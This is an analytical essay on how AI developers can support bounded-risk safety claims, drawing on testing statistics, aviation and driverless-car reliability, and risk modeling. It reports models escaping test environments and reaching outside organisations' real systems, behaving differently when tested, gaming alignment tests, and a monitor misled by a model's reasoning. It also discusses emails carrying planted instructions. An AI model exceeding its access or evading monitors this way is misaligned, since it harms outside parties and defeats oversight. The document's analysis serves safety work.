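A safety case for an AI system usually argues for a bounded-risk claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk".

An early framework, *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguishes four main arguments. A developer can argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it wouldn't try even though it could succeed, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Testers can refute a claim of inability by getting the model to do what it supposedly can't, and a claim about safeguards by getting past them. The claim that a model wouldn't try is harder to refute because some models can detect tests and change their behavior. Relying on AI advisers has the same problem, since the advisers may also behave differently when tested.

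*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds other types of claim, including comparison with a baseline, estimates of risk, and compliance with standards. The paper reviews 112 studies and finds that comparative claims often don't specify how safe the baseline is or how large a difference would matter. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release and to decisions based on it. Without that connection, a safety case can remain on file after events have refuted it.

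Even a detailed case can depend on untested assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind case that a model is incapable of scheming, or covertly working against the people who oversee it. The case assumes that evidence about human stealth applies to AI, and it divides a model's awareness of its situation into three components without showing that there are no others. It also leaves out harm that doesn't require stealth, so a model that is very bad at hiding its actions could still do damage.

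*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases have weak foundations. In aviation, it says, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because the developer found nothing wrong. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues warn that such work could become "paper safety", their field's term for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

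Part of the answer, according to Lee and colleagues, is that developers discover what a model can do after training it. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade should survive a collision with a bird, but an AI developer often can't explain why a model refuses a request, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. That doesn't excuse starting late. Feakins and colleagues, for instance, suggest limiting a model's knowledge of weapons by changing its training. A developer that lists hazards before training can also say in advance which test results would make it stop.

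### Do companies make refutable claims?

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's outside investigations of AI companies, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity in September, responding to proposals that outside groups should verify companies' safety cases and their commitments to slow down. Cotra argues that this is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

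Cotra attributes this to the immaturity of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, they can't easily tell whether training has taught it to game the test. AI might also suddenly start to improve itself much faster, which makes it hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the next few months.

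Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about how a company could lose control of its models, look for ways to test those hypotheses, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry could judge both the company and the investigators.

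xAI's limits on test scores are an exception to Cotra's description, but they concern answers to test questions, not the chance of losing control. If regulators demanded more numbers of this kind now, companies might choose ones that are easy to meet and have little to do with the danger. Forecasts of precursors seem less vulnerable to this, as long as the investigators choose the events. A company could be asked, for example, how often its agents will try to disable their monitoring in the next three months, and its own logs would show whether it was right.

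## How small a risk testing can show

Before a company has logs from real use, its main evidence that risk is below a given limit is usually the tests that the system passed. How low a limit the tests can support depends first on how many there were.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the office agent leaks with probability *p* on each task. The vendor runs *n* test tasks, which are independent of each other and representative of the firm's real work, and sees no leak. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit on the leak rate is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty, so the vendor sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

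*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The firm gives the agent a million tasks a day, so the vendor still can't rule out 300 leaks a day.

| Limit on the leak rate | Clean tasks needed for 95 percent confidence | Time at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the agent's rate without its filter) | 300,000 | 7 hours |
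| 1 in 10 million (the vendor's promise) | 30 million | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8 years |
| 1 in 7 billion (a 95 percent chance of a year without leaks) | 21 billion | 58 years |

No number of tests brings the limit down to zero, which is Popper's asymmetry in numerical form.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that leaks once in 30 million tasks is three times better than the vendor promised, yet it has a 63 percent chance of leaking at least once in a test of 30 million tasks. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times better than promised. The vendor can instead allow one leak in a test of 47 million tasks, or two in a test of 63 million, but it has to choose which test to use before it starts. If it extends the test after every leak until the results meet the target, it will pass bad agents more than one time in twenty.

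### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

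Testing would still take too long if bugs were fixed as they were found. Butler and Finelli of NASA used data from an experiment that recorded how the failure rates of six programs fell as researchers removed bugs. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long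 time.

They also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when its clean record is the only information available. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is 50 percent. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has only a 9 percent chance of running cleanly for the next 10,000. A good track record on earlier projects helps less than one might hope. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will.

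Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to about 16 months. The office agent's vendor can similarly save time by running thousands of copies in parallel, so three billion tests needn't take eight years. But somebody has to check each output for leaks. Running and checking three billion tests at one cent each would cost $30 million, and a cent is probably too little to pay a human to read an output.

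### How driverless cars caught up with a claim

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

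Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could support a claim about injury risk. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety against fatal crashes through test-driving alone before release, and would also need other methods.

One such method uses what engineers knew before the cars reached the road. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and then calculates with the most pessimistic distribution that fits it.

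In their example, engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and are 90 percent confident, before any road test, that they have built one. A pessimistic reading is that there is a 90 percent chance the car only just meets the goal and a 10 percent chance it is slightly more dangerous than a human. Of all the cars worse than a human, one that is only slightly worse is the least likely to be caught by a road test. The odds in the car's favor start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply them by about 2.1. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about *e*<sup>*n* × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸</sup>, which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

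Engineers who start with only 10 percent confidence have odds of 1 to 9. They need to raise those odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. No amount of driving will support a claim stricter than the original goal, because the engineers never expressed any belief about rates below it.

This reduction in testing is justified only if the 90 percent confidence rests on evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from verifying a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without relying on machine learning. The office agent's outgoing-mail filter might play the same role if it is simple enough to verify. If the firm had 90 percent confidence that the filtered agent leaks at most once in a billion tasks, it would need about 7.5 million clean tasks to support the vendor's promise, instead of 30 million.

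The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that should step in when a car is about to do something unsafe. If the monitor's log records four errors but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to treat the data cautiously.

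By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or roughly 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

The human baseline comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

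The comparison also covers only cities with no appreciable snowfall, and its baseline doesn't adjust for the time of day. The baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, made its own comparison of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), they had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35 percent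 in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the robotaxis did slightly worse than people, though on a small sample.

The evidence is strong for injuries but weaker for deaths, even though Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no deadlier. Waymo's main comparison also doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

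Waymo also collected these miles by carrying passengers. RAND was right that nobody could have driven them before release, so the public faced the risk while the evidence built up. That was defensible because a company can start with a few cars and stop them all after a bad crash. An AI developer can't gather evidence about the risk of a pandemic this way.

### Why finding no effect isn't a limit

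A study can find no significant difference without proving that a risk is small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

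Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.759).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

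Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

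The upper end of such an interval can serve as a limit. A developer that had promised in advance that its model would not triple a beginner's chance of success could cite this trial in support, but not if it had promised that the model would not double that chance. Either promise would also have to name the models it covers, since the result provides little evidence about systems released a year later. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate even for the models available at the time.

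### Where the formula fails for AI

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the firm's tasks involves two clients with nearly the same name, and the agent mixes them up and leaks in 1 in 1,000 of those tasks. Its real leak rate is one in a million, ten times the promised limit. If the vendor's test set contains no such clients, the agent can pass 30 million tests, and the vendor will announce that it met the limit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

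Tests that are too similar cause a related error. A vendor might write 100 emails and have a program produce 100 variants of each by changing names and dates. If the agent handles all variants of an email the same way, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper limit is 3 percent, or 30,000 leaks a day, instead of 0.03 percent.

Developers also keep changing their models. If the vendor updates the agent every week, no version handles more than seven million tasks, and the lowest limit on risk that a week without incidents can support is about one in 2.3 million. Salako and Muhammad describe work that carries evidence over from an old version to a new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a software fix that changes a few lines, but it is harder to justify for a newly trained model, which can differ from its predecessor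 in ways nobody chose.

The formula doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. If one email in a trillion would make the agent hand over a file, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The useful quantity is then the skill and time needed to find a working attack, which 3/*n* doesn't measure.

The hardest case is a model that recognizes tests. It may do so without any plan to deceive, having learned to be careful with inputs that look like those in its training. Suppose the agent recognizes a test in a fraction *r* of cases and never leaks when it does. Then only about *n*(1 − *r*) of *n* tests show how it behaves when it takes the work to be real, and the limit on its leak rate in such cases rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). The tests support no limit if it recognizes all of them, and if it recognizes 99 in 100,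 then 30 million clean tests support a limit of only one in 100,000, which is no better than the agent's rate without its filter.

Running more tests of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the model recognizes every test. The vendor also can't easily measure *r*, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The vendor could replay recorded tasks from real offices, which should look less artificial, or check a random sample of the agent's work after release. The random sample would give better evidence, but the vendor would get it only after the leaks had started.

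### Estimating rare failures directly

Testers can run far fewer tests if they concentrate on the dangerous cases and then correct for how rare those cases are. Statisticians call one version of this importance sampling. Suppose that tasks involving similar client names make up 1 in 10,000 of the firm's work. If the agent passes 3,000 tests on such tasks, its leak rate on them is at most 1 in 1,000, so they contribute at most one leak per ten million tasks overall. The vendor would have needed 30 million ordinary tests to establish the same limit.

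This works only if the vendor knows how common such tasks are and hasn't missed another dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers already use such methods to find rare hazardous traffic scenarios, but typically need a validated simulation or similarly detailed information to do so. Finding unforeseen kinds of failure is a separate problem.

Testers have another shortcut with language models, because a model computes a probability for each possible next word before it picks one. A tester with access to those probabilities can find that a harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance without generating a million replies. The tester can also use the riskiest emails in a sample to estimate the risk of the worst one in a much larger batch. But a model can word the same leak in countless ways, and the extrapolation assumes that risk rises smoothly from one email to the next. Littlewood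 and Strigini warned against assuming this for software, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

### Modeling risk without failure data

For catastrophes, analysts have no failures to count and can't test the whole event, but they can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *event tree analysis*, they start from something that goes wrong and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. The US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large application of this method. It also used fault trees, which work backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

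An event tree for the office agent might begin with 1,000 emails a year that contain planted instructions. If the agent obeys 1 in 50, it will try to send out 20 files a year. If the filter stops 99 of every 100, the firm should expect one leak every five years.

That answer holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. An outsider clever enough to fool the agent may also know how to disguise a file, so the filter might stop only half of those 20. The firm would then have ten leaks a year, fifty times the earlier figure, even though neither safeguard's average performance has changed.

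*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most current models of AI risk assume the quantities they combine are independent, and rarely justify this. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Analysts could estimate how each pair of quantities is related, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

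A Bayesian network can include such connections. The analyst draws a diagram of what influences what and gives each item's probability under every combination of its causes. The analyst can then use new evidence, such as a test result or an incident, to update all the estimates. Size is again a problem, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't directly represent feedback, as when attackers change tactics after the firm installs a filter.

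Experts supply most of the numbers used to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. In structured elicitation, a facilitator asks each expert for a range for each step and combines the answers. Jackson and colleagues review one such method, by Murray and others, that starts from historical data on attacks without AI. Experts then judge how much a model's test scores should raise estimates of how many attackers there are, how active they are and how often they succeed. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

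The biology trial provides a rare check on expert forecasts. Before it ended, specialists and practiced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would finish. It is still unclear whether they were also wrong that AI would roughly double the success rate, because a doubling lies inside the trial's interval.

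Experts in both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' estimates sometimes correlate highly with those of human experts. They also note that this approach is circular, because the developer would be using AI to estimate the danger of AI, and that a more capable system might slant its answers.

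The review came out of a workshop with 22 specialists and was published in September 2026 by SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit where several of the authors work. It is timely because the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and the review finds no consensus on what that is. The largest gap is validation, because analysts have no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against and can't wait for one, since the modeling is meant to help prevent them.

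Analysts can still check parts of a model, or vary each input to see which ones affect the result most. If doubling the number of attackers barely changes the result, a poor estimate of that number matters little. Analysts can also build several models on different assumptions and see where the results differ.

A risk model still includes only the scenarios its builders chose. As participants in the workshop observed, its total therefore tends to be a lower bound on the real risk, while a bounded-risk claim needs an upper bound. If a developer adds up the risks from its scenarios and gets 1 in 10,000, it has shown, at best, that the real risk is at least about that high.

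Comparing safeguards is easier than showing that risk is within a limit. If a firm's expected losses from leaks are $2 million a year under one model and $40 million under another, the firm can't tell whether it is within its limit. But if a second filter cuts losses more than staff training does under both models, the firm has a decent reason to buy the filter first.

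## Harms that nobody has listed

The risk that a system really poses includes the scenarios missing from its risk model, so it has two parts:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk

Suppose a developer promises that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model is at most 1 in 10,000, and the risks from the scenarios on its list add up to 1 in 20,000. The promise holds only if everything missing from the list adds no more than another 1 in 20,000. The developer can try to estimate this unlisted risk, cap it by limiting how much damage the system could do, or admit that it doesn't know. If it publishes the listed total as the total risk, it is in effect estimating the unlisted risk at zero.

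Testing can cover causes of harm that nobody listed, but only for the harms that testers check for. If the office agent completes 30 million representative tasks without a leak, the resulting limit applies to leaks from every cause, including causes nobody thought of. But if the agent was also deleting records, a harm nobody had listed in the risk analysis, and the testers checked only for leaks, the test would provide no evidence about deletions.

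Some hazards are missing from a list because nobody knows about them, and others because the analyst didn't ask the people who did. If another law firm lost files last year because its agent could read the recycle bin, a phone call to that firm would have put the hazard on the list. When nobody knows about a hazard, a firm can only try to limit the damage. The best-documented recent case in AI began with a hazard that somebody already knew about.

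### An open connection at Anthropic

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company responded two days later by starting a review of its own cybersecurity tests and stopping new ones. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems.

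In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed until the July review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything either.

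Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for a planned independent investigation by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the hazard had gone unnoticed for about six months.

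Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is good evidence that the harm was rare, but only because Anthropic now knew what to look for. Claude did not review the other 98 percent of the transcripts, which could contain some other harm.

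An open internet connection is a familiar kind of fault, and Anthropic itself named several checks that could have caught it, such as validating every route to the internet before the tests began. The models' behavior was harder to foresee. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models said they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and read the evidence in a biased way. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its audits hadn't led it to expect anything this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its bounds.

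The harm came from a combination of things that were each fairly familiar. Anthropic separately claims that its list of threats is sufficient, but it also writes that its tests probably have other gaps.

### Searching for missing hazards

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explicitly deals with unlisted hazards. It covers cars that work as designed but misjudge the road. Engineers sort driving situations into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They evaluate the known hazardous situations one by one, and change the car or restrict its use where the risk is too high. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown hazardous situations is low enough.

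Suppose the acceptable rate is one injury per 10 million kilometers, and the known hazardous situations account for half of it. The unknown ones may then cause at most one injury per 20 million kilometers. To show this by the zero-failure bound, the car would need to cover about 60 million kilometers without an injury from an unforeseen cause. When testing reveals a new hazardous situation, it counts as known from then on, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes in a safety case for an automatic brake that detects pedestrians. The engineers then deal with it and estimate how likely the car is to meet other unknown situations.

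This gives the unlisted term its own budget, which most AI risk models don't do. But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO provides no way to measure how many hazardous situations there are or how often they occur, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes engineers can write complete enough specifications before the cars are on the road. The 2022 edition partly addresses this objection with a new clause on monitoring cars in use, which includes checking whether the manufacturer's estimate at release was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it wouldn't help with emails that contain planted instructions.

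Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to search for hazards on paper, before anything has gone wrong. Mylius (2025) sets out four steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is not given, is given when it is unsafe, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each harmful case could come about.

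After a leak, the office manager might never give the command to switch off the office agent, might give it halfway through a court filing, might give it too late, or might switch the agent back on too soon. When the analyst asks why the command might come too late, she finds that the filter's reports reach the manager only on Fridays. The agent can therefore go on leaking from Monday to Friday while the filter, the reports and the manager all work as intended. An analyst who asked only which part might break would have missed this delay.

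Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company whose staff use an AI coding agent. They found, among other things, that an order to stop the agent could come too late, because the monitoring that developers described reviews a session only after it ends.

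Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that no significant risk is missing. That seems right, but a systematic method doesn't provide that certainty either. Carlucci and colleagues note that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly identify different hazards. They present their own hazards as candidates and give no likelihoods, because figures based on public information would look more reliable than they are. The hazards found also depend on where the analyst draws the edge of the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues draw it at the boundary of a single developer. They weren't studying evaluations, but an analysis of Anthropic's tests with that boundary would have left out Irregular, and so would have missed the misunderstanding about who had closed the connection.

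### Estimating the chance of a surprise

Statisticians can estimate how often surprises will happen without knowing what they will be. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined drawing animals at random from a large population. If the sample contains *N* animals, and *n*<sub>1</sub> species appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*. Good credited Alan Turing with the idea, and it is now called the Good-Turing estimate.

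Suppose a register holds 10,000 incidents involving office agents, sorted by cause, and 30 of the causes appear exactly once. The chance that the next incident has a cause that isn't in the register is then about 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives an interpretation that makes the formula easier to understand. Of the 10,000 incidents in the register, 30 have a cause that appears nowhere else, so each of those 30 would have surprised somebody who had seen only the other 9,999. If all the incidents come from the same source in random order, the next one is about as likely to be a surprise as one picked at random from the register.

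A single firm would have trouble filling such a register. The office agent would take nearly three years to produce 10,000 leaks without its filter, and about 270 years at the rate the vendor promised. Firms would have to pool their incidents or count blocked attempts too. The estimate is also more reliable when *n*<sub>1</sub> is large. If every cause in a short register happened to appear twice, the estimate would be an implausible zero.

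The formula works only if the next incident comes from the same population as the earlier ones. If the vendor releases version 4 of the agent, and 5 percent of its incidents come from a feature that version 3 didn't have, the chance of a surprise is at least 5 percent. That is almost 17 times the estimate, and nothing in the register could have revealed it. New attack methods cause the same problem, as do undetected incidents like those at the organizations that Claude got into.

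The estimate also counts every incident equally. If the 997 familiar incidents in the next 1,000 cost $20,000 each, their total cost is about $20 million. Just one of the three unfamiliar incidents could cost as much if it exposed the entire client file. So unfamiliar incidents could make up 0.3 percent of incidents but half or more of the harm. The method can't be applied to catastrophes, because the register contains none.

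Whoever sorts the incidents also influences the estimate. If the register has a single entry for "wrong recipient", few causes will appear only once. If it has a separate entry for every pair of names that the agent confused, thousands of causes may appear only once. A vendor that wants a low estimate can use broad categories.

### Limiting harm from unknown causes

Some precautions work without anybody identifying the hazard. Hansson's bridge that can carry twice its expected load will survive an unusually heavy load of any kind, though not the loss of the ground under its foundations. A safety margin protects only against hazards that act on the quantity it applies to. The firm could add a margin to its limit on leaks by tolerating 36 a year but requiring the vendor to show that the listed causes produce at most 18. That leaves room for 18 leaks from other causes, but somebody has to guess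 that 18 is enough. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because of much the same difficulty.

Layered safeguards are more general. The outgoing-mail filter stops a confidential file whether the agent misread a name, obeyed a planted instruction or did something nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company added after the July incidents. It blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing which setting is wrong. Anthropic's monitors found more setup errors that models had used, though none had compromised outside systems.

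But a single cause can make several layers of safeguards fail. Anthropic took the incident it considered most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and checked whether a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions would have caught it. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

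Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower way for layers of safeguards to fail together. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to get work done, so they weaken every safeguard at the same time.

A staged release limits how much harm an unforeseen hazard can do before somebody notices it. The firm might start the agent in one department, with 10,000 tasks a day, and expand after a month without incident, or 300,000 tasks. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million tasks has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in that month, but will occur about every ten days once the whole firm uses the agent. The month also won't reveal harms that take years to appear, or attackers who target the product only when many firms have it. And a staged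 release limits harm only if the early stage is as contained as the firm believes. Anthropic's tests were meant to be sealed off, yet in one of them the model's code ran on 15 real systems.

Incident reporting is the obvious way to address hazards that somebody already knows about. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records within two days, and Anthropic's reports give every other developer a reason to check its own connections. Medical device makers have to keep looking for such problems after a product goes on sale. But a report comes too late to help the first victim, and it depends on somebody noticing the incident and being willing to publish it.

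### Going ahead without a limit

For catastrophes, none of these methods gives a very trustworthy upper limit on the risk from unlisted harms. Under a strict precautionary principle, a developer shouldn't proceed until it can show such a limit. Milder versions require less. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

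The usual objection to requiring a bound on unlisted harms is that it would forbid every new technology, because nobody can bound the risk of a harm they haven't thought of. Not using the agent also carries unlisted risks, since the clerks who do the work instead may make mistakes that no one has studied, so the rule seems to forbid both options if it is applied evenly.

Feakins and colleagues meet a similar problem in ordinary risk assessment. If the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the risk infinite, and a safeguard can reduce the risk only by eliminating that chance entirely. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. This would at least get developers to take easy, obvious precautions, such as checking that a test network is closed. But nobody can apply the rule to unlisted harms without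 knowing how much risk a precaution removes. A developer could also do everything reasonably practicable and still leave the risk far above any level the public would tolerate.

Reversible harms are easier to handle. Suppose the firm uses an agent only to file documents on an internal system with nightly backups. The agent may misfile them in ways nobody foresaw, and the firm can't say how likely that is. But the firm can limit the damage without knowing the probability, because at worst it restores the backup and loses a day's work. If the strict rule accepts such a limit, it no longer forbids every new technology, and the two sides have little left to argue about in these cases.

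The firm should still restore a backup as a test before it relies on backups to limit the damage. Anthropic admits that a test environment containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. But that limited the damage only until the environment was connected to the outside.

The precautionary answer is much stronger for irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic, because a staged release might reveal the hazard only by causing the catastrophe. An unforeseen flaw in an airliner destroys one aircraft, and regulators can ground the rest. The fact that society accepted airliners without knowing every way they could fail therefore does little to weaken the case for precaution here.

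Refusing a technology can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a treatment. This harm grows with every year of waiting. But a society that delays a technology can still adopt it later, and it has no such second chance after an unrecoverable catastrophe. The argument therefore supports postponement better than a permanent ban, and it supports postponement only if somebody uses the time to search for unlisted hazards or to build better caps on the damage.

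Many cases fall in between, and how the model is released can decide them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off after the first surprise. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anybody can keep a copy that the company can't recall. The same unlisted hazard could therefore be a reason to withhold the weights but not a reason to keep the model off the company's own servers.

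## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as a test case

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, has a separate term for unlisted harms. Its main claim about misalignment is that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. This is a bounded-risk claim, and Anthropic supports it with eight numbered claims detailed enough for critics to say which ones they reject.

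### From "very low" to "low"

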